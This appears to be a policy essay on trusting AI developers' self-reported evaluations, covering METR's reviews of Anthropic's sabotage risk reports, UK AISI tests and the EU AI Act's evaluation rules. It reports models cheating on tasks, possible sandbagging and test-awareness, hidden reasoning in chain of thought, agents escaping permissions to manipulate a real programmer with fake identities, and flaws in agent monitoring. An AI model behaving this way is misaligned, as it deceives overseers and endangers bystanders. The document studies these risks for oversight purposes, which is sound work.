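OpenAI had pressed for the second approach. Before Astra's release, it used its own settings to get a score of 38.3% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and published the result, which beat the 30.2% record held by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, acknowledged in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that different settings raise a problem of fairness, but he accepted them as long as developers clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now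 runs adapted setups itself and labels the results. OpenAI had a fair point in this case that the outside test missed some of what its model could do.

The objection to custom setups is that a person can build part of the solution into them. An older Anthropic model scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-built setup and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. This objection applies less to the adapted setup for Astra, because it improves the model's memory in general and contains no strategy for a particular game.

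### What a discount would correct

Suppose a buyer took Donahue's average at face value and subtracted five points from every score that a developer published.

| Score | Developer's figure | After the discount | Outsider's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond | 85.7% | 80.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond | 65% | 60% | about 55% |
| o3 on FrontierMath | over 25% | over 20% | about 10% |
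| GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | 95% | 100% or 70.3% |

The discount would be too large for GPT-5 and far too small for o3. For the seven true self-reports in Epoch AI's comparison, it would increase the average error from 1.2 points to 3.9. It also wouldn't help the buyer choose between models if all the scores came from developers, because subtracting the same number from each score leaves the order unchanged.

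How well a discount works depends on why the score is too high. A developer that invents a score can cancel a five-point discount by adding five points. Surprise re-runs with a penalty for false scores would deter this better. None of the gaps described here clearly involved an invented number, although LeCun's admission about Llama 4 comes closest.

A discount works better for selective reporting, because choosing the best of several results raises a score by a fairly predictable amount. But the right discount depends on how many results the developer chose from. In the earlier example, the score would need no discount if the developer had tested one version and a discount of 4.7 points if it had tested 20. Only the developer knows how many it tested, so requiring it to disclose every version and setting it tried would be more useful than a fixed deduction.

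When two scores differ because their setups differ, discounting the higher one does not make it more accurate. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores of 100% and 70.3% are both accurate, and a figure halfway between them would describe neither setup. Readers need to know which setup produced a score and, ideally, how rival models scored in the same setup. Until an outsider has run such a test, a buyer could reasonably treat a developer's score as the best the model is likely to do.

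### Tests that developers want to fail

The close agreement on GPQA Diamond is weak evidence about tests for dangerous abilities, where developers gain from a low score. The choice of setup can lower a score. On ARC-AGI-3, Gemini 4 Argon scored about half as high with the standard setup as with the adapted one. A developer that tested for a dangerous skill with only a basic setup could honestly report a similar underestimate.

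Outsiders are also less able to re-run these tests, because developers keep many of the questions private and the models they sell may refuse to answer dangerous ones. In a collection of published results, Reuel and colleagues found that only 0.8% of those on safety benchmarks came from developers alone, compared with 15.1% for benchmarks of multi-step tasks. These figures leave out any dangerous-capability tests that developers ran in private.

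According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which no model it had released to the public had reached before. These findings deserve a good deal of credit because admitting them went against the company's own interest.

The biology results are harder to interpret. Scores on one group of tests fell slightly, and Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than its predecessor did. thezvi worried that the model might be underperforming on purpose. If so, an outsider who repeated the tests could get the same low scores, just as California's laboratory got clean readings from Volkswagen's cars.

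## Outside reviews and government tests of frontier AI models

Anyone with access to a model can re-run a public benchmark, but a developer's claim that its model is safe enough to use rests on an argument, and much of the evidence for it stays inside the company. Outsiders can review that argument and evidence, or test the model themselves. Reviewing mainly helps confirm the developer's claims, while running different tests adds what the Frontier Model Forum calls methodological independence. METR, one of the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face incident, has done both. Government institutes in Britain and the United States mainly run tests.

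### Anthropic's first sabotage report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's own models would, on their own initiative, take harmful actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk from the models in use in summer 2025 to be very low, but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by an internal team and one by METR.

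METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the three claims behind this conclusion. The first is that Claude Opus 4, the main model in question, was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes. The other two are that it could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Anthropic then examined nine ways sabotage might happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data.

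METR read the full, unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, samples of data from Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour, and the internal evidence Anthropic had used to rule out a dangerous level of autonomy. It also asked staff questions in writing and on calls. But it ran no new tests of the model for this review, and relied on Anthropic's results and on measurements it had made earlier for other purposes.

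METR also asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of statements that had to be true for METR's reasoning to hold. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous abilities could be. A checklist like this makes it riskier for a company to hide an awkward fact, because the company has to make a false statement rather than just leave the fact out of a report. METR could not publish the answers itself, but it asked Anthropic to let its own employees read them so that someone inside might notice an error.

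METR had few ways to check Anthropic's checklist answers. It planned to interview employees who had not seen them, and Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

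METR still uncovered a mistake by asking Anthropic a follow-up question. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may keep the bad reasoning but stop writing it down. METR reports that Anthropic first described this kind of training pressure as negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but Anthropic's staff had been wrong about how their own company trained the model, which insiders should be able to check.

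Anthropic chose the redactions and asked METR to comment on them publicly. The redactions covered details of how Anthropic filtered training data, trained its models and changed them between generations. METR judged the redactions justified because these details could help competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models. It also confirmed that the public version marked each redaction. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement, and changed nothing.

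METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main concern was that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims "instinctively", without writing about them. If so, a chain of thought that showed no bad aims was weaker evidence than Anthropic supposed. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor objections. The published version listed three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the others.

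### Would the tests have caught a bad model?

The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), covered a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again gave METR an unredacted report and a draft internal review, and it answered more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though this time it found more of the supporting argument weak.

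METR and Anthropic disagreed mainly about Anthropic's "alignment assessment", which looked for harmful aims using simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internal workings and checks on real use. METR accepted that Anthropic had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals, but marked itself "uncertain" about the further claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment.

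How strongly a clean result suggests that a model is safe depends on the test's sensitivity, meaning the share of bad models it would catch. If safe models always pass and the test would catch 90% of models with dangerous goals, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is safe by ten. If the test would catch only 40%, a pass multiplies those odds by about 1.7.

METR had two reasons to suspect that the assessment's sensitivity was low. The model could probably tell that many of the scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. The assessment had also missed some mild misbehaviour, so it might have missed more serious problems too. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. It warned that the comparison was rough because it had used different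 infrastructure and cheating-detection methods for the two models.

METR dropped or softened some objections because of information that readers cannot see. Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its training tasks for any that rewarded seeking power. The company told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that a basic human check suggested these were no more worrying than the rest. Anthropic also disclosed that an experiment testing whether the model could secretly carry out a harmful side task had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more worried about undiscovered mistakes in the other experiments.

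The public version of Anthropic's report had five redactions. METR considered them reasonable, although it thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one of them with little harm. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of METR's review altogether. METR was free to say throughout that it was working on a review, so people might have noticed if none had appeared. In the end, METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less about how the two models' training differed.

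After seeing a draft of METR's review, Anthropic revised its report, and METR withdrew two significant and six minor objections. METR published reviews of both versions and recommends the review of the original. Publishing both helps readers judge how much credit to give Anthropic's own work. With only the later review, readers would credit Anthropic's staff with an argument that an outsider had helped to repair, and might then trust the next unreviewed report too much.

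### A survey of sixteen employees

The third review, published in May 2026, was more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer show what it couldn't do. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

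Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, summaries of its conversations with respondents, an internal review and some results from its monitoring of how fast its research was moving. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several faults in the survey:

- The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, all 16 would have ticked it.
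- The table containing the key question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards a low estimate.
- Five people first gave more worrying answers, and Anthropic followed up with those five. Anyone who had ticked the reassuring box by mistake got no such prompt to reconsider, so the follow-ups could only make the result more comforting.
- METR's own randomised trials of AI tools had left it sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their work.

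Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR wrote more accurately that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it had to take this partly on trust because it saw only summaries of the conversations.

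Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in Anthropic's argument, which treated the absence of full automation as enough to call the risk low. METR pointed out that AI could speed up research enormously before full automation, for example by doing all the engineering and experiments while people still chose the direction.

METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this. It agreed because of its own evaluations and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any important field. With Anthropic's original evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. The public evidence became available only after release, so it could not have informed the decision to release the model.

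Anthropic again had the right to veto this review, but it asked for no redactions. METR dropped one significant and one minor objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the survey result. The larger problems with the survey remained.

### An assessment that METR designed

In all three reviews, Anthropic wrote the argument and METR responded to it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which METR instead chose the question, ran its own evaluations and wrote the assessment. Each company gave METR information about how staff used and monitored AI, and access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought.

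METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to find and stop it.

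A review of a safety report on a released model might not have addressed this. The pilot covered whole companies, regardless of what they had released, and included models that the public could not use. It also gave METR more freedom to publish. The companies could decide which of their confidential facts appeared, but had no right to approve the final report. They received a draft a week in advance, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

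METR openly acknowledged the arrangement's weaknesses. Any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its information, so readers who saw four companies named could not tell whether a fifth had left because METR's findings about it were damaging. METR also let companies remove supporting details, and explicitly disclosed a removal only when it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions.

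METR's need to stay on good terms with the companies also influenced what it wrote. It held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR depends on the companies for access, which donors cannot provide. It does not depend on them for money. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

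### More access, and heavier redactions

Later in 2026, METR found a clear difference between what Anthropic told the public and what its internal data showed. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR examined about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. It also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

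The estimate is uncertain. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate and notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR said the redactions limited how precisely it could describe the acceleration. In October 2025, METR had been able to tell readers that the redactions were small and fair. A year later, the public version left out some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions.

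Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would show others how to go faster. This worry is reasonable and applies to much of the evidence that outsiders most need. Where the details are dangerous to publish, readers have to trust the reviewer's judgement much as they would otherwise have trusted the company's.

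McCandlish also said that METR was completely free to reach its own conclusions, and that many matched his. His agreement adds some weight to the finding, since the company had publicly called for a slower pace and gained little from confirming that it was speeding up. But it had also announced plans to sell shares to the public, and investors might have welcomed the news.

Anthropic had already agreed to closer scrutiny under a separate arrangement. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of details such as customer data and model design. This is better than giving Anthropic a veto over publication, and access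 to internal systems makes the evaluators less dependent on the documents Anthropic chooses to show them. But the access is voluntary, and no law stops Anthropic from ending it.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government but has no more power than METR to demand access to a model. It gets access through voluntary agreements with the largest developers, according to *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей*, a Russian-language news report from The Insider. AISI has usually tested models before public release.

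Another government can also interrupt this access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays reports that the White House asked the two companies not to share their latest models with AISI, a well-funded public institute, until American authorities had tested them. The companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22. METR, a private non-profit, published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5 the same day, but AISI reportedly could not test the model before launch.

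When AISI does get access, it publishes findings that may reflect badly on developers. In July 2026 it reported how often five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in simulated hacking exercises, for instance by searching the internet for the solution. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treated these as minimum figures because the AI system it used to detect cheating may have missed some cases.

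A program that checks only whether a model found the right answer will count a cheated solution as a success, so a developer's own score can overstate the model's skill even if nobody at the company meant to inflate it. Asking the models about their conduct didn't solve the problem, because they described what they had done as wrong in fewer than half of the cases.

AISI made a more serious finding weeks later, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on July 28. The team traced the data to one hacking exercise that AISI had run 122 times with seven models. ETV Bharat's *UK AI Safety Body Finds OpenAI, Anthropic Agents Breached Security Rules* (2026) reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an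 agent invented several online identities to pressure a volunteer programmer into accepting malicious code. The programmer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

AISI said that it had never seen a model aim this kind of manipulation at real people. A researcher at the non-profit CivAI told reporters that the episode suggested Anthropic had less control over its models than it believed. But the episode does not prove that the companies' own testers had missed the behaviour. Anthropic said it was working with AISI and conducting its own investigation, which does not establish what it had seen earlier.

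The test conditions also make the result a poor estimate of how often customers will see such behaviour. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards that block misuse in the public versions, so that it could measure the models' full ability. It had also set up some of the prompts wrongly, which made the task harder and pushed the model towards more extreme methods. The result is better evidence of what the model can do, which a test with every safeguard on might not have revealed. The incident also shows that testing a capable model can put bystanders at risk, whoever runs the test.

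### The American testing centre

The American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. It was until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). As of November 2026, it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

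Its access is also voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 set up a programme in which developers can give the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration finished the framework for these tests by early August but kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results, or even say whether a company took part.

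OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its Astra model for testing and called the process "productive". This is almost no evidence that the model is safe, because a developer whose model had done badly would be about as likely to say the same. The tests may be excellent and may have led OpenAI to fix serious problems, but outsiders can't tell from the announcement.

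Some secrecy is justified, because a published list of test questions would let developers train their models to pass, and detailed results on weapons or hacking could help criminals. But a government could keep the questions secret and still publish which models it tested, for how long and with what general result. The government could also protect the testers from political pressure. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear politics could alter or mute the findings, while others think the connection could bring the centre more influence and money.

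Some of the centre's work has reached the public through a partner. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average. The best model reached 67%. The models often answered even when they had recognised that a question could be dangerous. Scale kept the test data private so that developers could not train on it. This avoids the problem that made the public car emissions tests easy to defeat, but it also makes Scale's results harder to repeat.

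### What each arrangement could have detected

| Arrangement | Faults it is suited to finding | Faults it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports | Weak reasoning, poor evidence, answers that change on a second look | A false answer that no document or interview contradicts |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Abilities of unreleased models, weak monitoring inside companies | Problems at a company that quietly left |
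| METR staff inside Anthropic | Conflicts between public statements and internal records | Problems that neither the records nor the staff reveal |
| AISI's tests | Dangerous abilities and behaviour with safeguards off | How a company trains its models and uses them internally |
| CAISSI's tests | Possibly the same as AISI's, but the public cannot tell | Unknown |

Access to the model and access to the company are useful for different things. A government tester with only the finished model could not have discovered that Anthropic's first answer about training pressure was wrong, because that required investigating how the company had trained it. METR could have learned from Anthropic's documents that Mythos 5 would invent false identities to deceive a stranger only if Anthropic had already seen this happen and recorded it.

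Finding some faults requires both information about a company's internal systems and access to test them. METR employees have twice spent three weeks attacking the systems that companies use to monitor their own agents, once at Anthropic and once, with a colleague from Redwood, at OpenAI. METR reports that they found new vulnerabilities both times. A reviewer who only read a description of the monitoring might have judged it sound, and a tester with access only to the model could not have tested the monitoring.

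None of these arrangements reliably deals with a model that recognises tests and behaves better during them. The most relevant evidence would be records of what models do in ordinary work. If a company uses a model only internally, outsiders can see those records only if the company shares them.

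## What the EU accepts from developers and what it sends to outsiders

Developers choose whether to let METR and Britain's AISI examine their models, but the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, makes some outside checks compulsory. The act covers AI systems built for sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. In both cases, a company can often rely on its own checks, and sometimes its own evidence is enough to exempt it from an outside check.

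### Two routes for high-risk systems

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it falls into one of eight listed areas of use or is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that the system meets requirements such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Article 43 sets out two main procedures for this.

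Under "internal control", the provider checks itself. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management follows the Act, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the requirements, and checks its design and development process. It then signs a declaration of conformity. No outsider has to see any of this before the system goes on sale.

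Under the other procedure, in Annex VII, an outside organisation approved by a national authority (a "notified body") assesses the provider's quality management and technical documentation. The notified body can demand further tests, and must run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it.

The European Commission's *Article 43* explains that the procedure depends mostly on what the system is for. The dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July.

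| Use of the system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as face recognition, if the provider has fully applied official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics without those standards | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| The other seven areas, which include education, employment, policing and migration | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
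| Safety components of regulated products | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |

A biometrics provider can normally choose any notified body, much as European car makers could choose who tested their cars. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority assesses it instead.

The 2026 amendments added another exception, for companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission assigns the notified body and can take the work away immediately if the body performs badly. The provider still pays but cannot choose the body. This is a good safeguard, but it will rarely apply, because biometrics is the only one of the eight areas where the Act requires a notified body.

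Providers also first decide whether their system is high-risk. A system in one of the eight areas is exempt from most of the requirements if it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider must document its assessment and register the system. National authorities can ask to see the assessment, but the provider doesn't need their approval.

### What following a standard earns

Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows one, the law presumes that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees then has to show where the system falls short.

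This presumption comes from following the standard, not from the assessment procedure. A provider using internal control doesn't receive the certificate that a notified body issues. But two systems built to the same standard get the same presumption, even if a notified body examined only one of them. In the seven areas outside biometrics, a provider can approve its own system without following the standards, but it then loses the presumption and must be ready to prove compliance another way.

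The EU is much stricter about verifying carbon emissions than AI systems. Under its border levy, it disregards an importer's emissions figure unless the figure has been verified. The AI Act lets providers put most high-risk systems on the market on the basis of their own unverified declarations. A biometrics provider can also skip the notified body if it has applied the standards in full, and it judges for itself whether it has.

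The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas. Under Article 43, it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It has no experience to draw on yet, because the EU postponed the rules, originally due to apply from August 2026, after the standards and national authorities fell behind schedule.

Systems already on sale when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, and companies can keep selling new copies of them. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If neither the standards nor the "common specifications" that can replace them are available in December 2027, every new biometric system will need to be assessed by a notified body. Providers in the other seven areas will still approve their own systems, but without the presumption of conformity.

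### Outside evaluators for the most capable models

General-purpose models have separate rules. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the strictest apply to models that pose "systemic risk", currently those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Their providers must assess and reduce the risks, but the Act is vague about how. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) provides the details.

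The Code is voluntary. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Unlike harmonised standards, codes of practice give no presumption of conformity, and the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

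Appendix 3.5 of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Code, requires developers to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. The Code lists four such risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The evaluators must be independent of the developer in their finances, operations and management. The Code doesn't specify whether an ordinary fee counts as financial dependence.

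Evaluators must also know the subject, have experience of testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect trade secrets. The developer chooses them and explains its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must then give them adequate resources:

- access to the model, including, where appropriate, its chain of thought, its internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards
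- information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results
- enough time, with at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests
- computing power, staff and engineering support

The developer may not store or analyse evaluators' prompts or the model's replies without the evaluators' permission. Any report the evaluators write goes to the AI Office, and they control its publication, subject to confidentiality agreements. These terms are better than those of METR's early reviews, which Anthropic could have vetoed. But words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" leave a lot to the developer's judgement.

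### The two exemptions

A developer can skip the outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It makes this argument separately for each risk, so a model might be exempt from outside tests on manipulation but not on cyberattacks. The new model must meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
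2. On quick benchmarks of general ability and of the relevant dangerous abilities, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer can disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk, such as weaker safeguards.

The reference model must have either gone on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or been through the full risk assessment. The developer must also know the model well, which the Code assumes if the developer built it, and have no other reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable. If the reference model later stops qualifying, the developer has six months to find another or meet the full requirements.

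These conditions don't guarantee that an outsider ever tested the reference model. Models from before July 2025 did not have to go through the Code's assessment. For later models, the AI Office must have received the developer's report but need not have approved it. The developer may also have released the reference model under the Code's second exemption.

That exemption applies when a developer fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early. The Code gives the example of a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The developer must promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If it still appoints nobody, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. This means giving its own checks less credit because outside evidence is missing, but the Code doesn't specify how much less and leaves that to the developer.

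As worded, the rule also depends on whether the developer appointed an evaluator, not on whether a qualified one existed. An evaluator might turn down the work because the fee was too low or the confidentiality terms too strict. The AI Office would then have to decide whether the developer had made a real effort.

### How the wording changed

The third draft of the Code, which the European Commission (2025) published in March, had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final version, published four months later, has ten. The third draft had already left out performance indicators and strengthened the reporting commitments instead, so the Code relies heavily on what developers write in their reports.

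The name of the first exemption seems to have changed as well. An early version of METR's template for the safety frameworks that the Code requires had a section on "safely derived models". METR (2025) updated the template in August, after the final Code appeared, and that version calls the section "similarly safe or safer models". The old name suggests a new model built from one already known to be safe. The final text allows a comparison with any model, even another company's, that the developer knows well enough and for which it has the parameters and other necessary information. If the old name described the earlier exemption accurately, the exemption became broader.

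The independent experts who led the drafting wrote that it had involved difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. Developers' objections to compulsory outside testing are understandable. In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments, and that assessors' methods were inconsistent because the field had no technical standards. The Forum was writing generally, not commenting on the draft, but the second exemption addresses this shortage of qualified assessors.

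### An updated model that claims to be similarly safe

Suppose a company released Model A after a full assessment, including outside tests of its hacking ability. A year later it wants to release Model B, a cheaper version with extra training for office work. It claims that B is similarly safe with regard to cyberattacks and hires no outside evaluator.

| What the company must show | Evidence | Who produced it |
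|---|---|---|
| Model A is a valid reference | The full assessment of A | The company and the outside evaluators |
| B creates no new way to carry out an attack | An analysis of possible misuse | The company |
| B scores no higher than A | Benchmarks of general ability and hacking skill | The company |
| No other known difference raises the risk | Records of B's training and safeguards | The company |

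The third row depends on how precise the benchmark is, though it looks the most objective. Suppose the hacking test has 100 tasks, and A solves 44 and B solves 45. The company could call the one-point difference negligible. But if the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from B scoring about 13 points lower than A to B scoring 15 points higher. B could be much better at hacking than A, and this test would often fail to detect it.

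A less precise test therefore makes it easier to claim that two models are alike. The Code tries to prevent this by requiring a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors. A careful company would ask whether the results rule out a worrying increase, rather than whether they prove one. With the same success rates, it would need about 2,100 tasks to measure the difference to within three percentage points. Running both models on the same tasks could reduce that number, but a quick benchmark may still have too few.

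The company could also miss an improvement by giving B a weaker test setup than A. This would break the Code, which requires developers to use state-of-the-art methods to bring out a model's abilities. But without an outside evaluator, the company's staff might be the only people who know what the test left out.

The fourth row covers known differences. The extra training for office work might have made B better at navigating corporate networks, but this would count against the claim only if someone at the company had noticed.

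Nobody outside the company has to approve the claim before B goes on sale. The company must give the AI Office its reasons in an unredacted report, normally by the release date. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim one. In the interim report, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. It doesn't have to include the argument that B is similarly safe, so B could be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office reads that argument.

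The full report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples could reveal that the test was broken or that the model kept refusing to answer, but they can't confirm a score of 45%.

The public may learn even less, because developers don't have to publish a summary of the report on a similarly safe model. They also don't have to give outside evaluators the free access after release that the Code otherwise requires, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Outsiders could test the public version of B, but it might refuse to attempt the hacking tasks.

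### The Commission's power to test models itself

Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it. It can also order corrective measures and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

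The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 but does not appear to have used Article 92 yet. In late August the AI Office took a milder first step and sent formal requests for information, its first. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were not as simple as that suggests. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set asked about safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. The Commission didn't name the recipients, though they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. If the answers are inadequate, an evaluation under Article 92 could follow.

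Staffing may limit how often the Commission can run its own tests. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. The Code's lead drafters had wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and recommended copying the higher pay and faster hiring at Britain's AISI. Researchers and campaigners have urged the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

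### Scarce evaluators and self-reported similarity

The best argument for the first exemption is that it saves evaluators' time for the models that need it most. The lead drafters assumed that the Code's rules on systemic risk would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Suppose ten companies each released six updates a year, and every update needed a separate 20-day outside test for each of the four risks. Evaluators would have to run 240 tests a year, enough to keep about 22 teams busy full-time. Many of the updates would be cheaper or slightly altered versions of models that evaluators had already tested, and customers would wait a month for each one.

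The exemption also shouldn't cover a company's most capable model yet, because a clear rise in benchmark scores breaks the second condition. To release such a model without outside tests, a developer would have to use the other exemption and show that it had searched for an evaluator.

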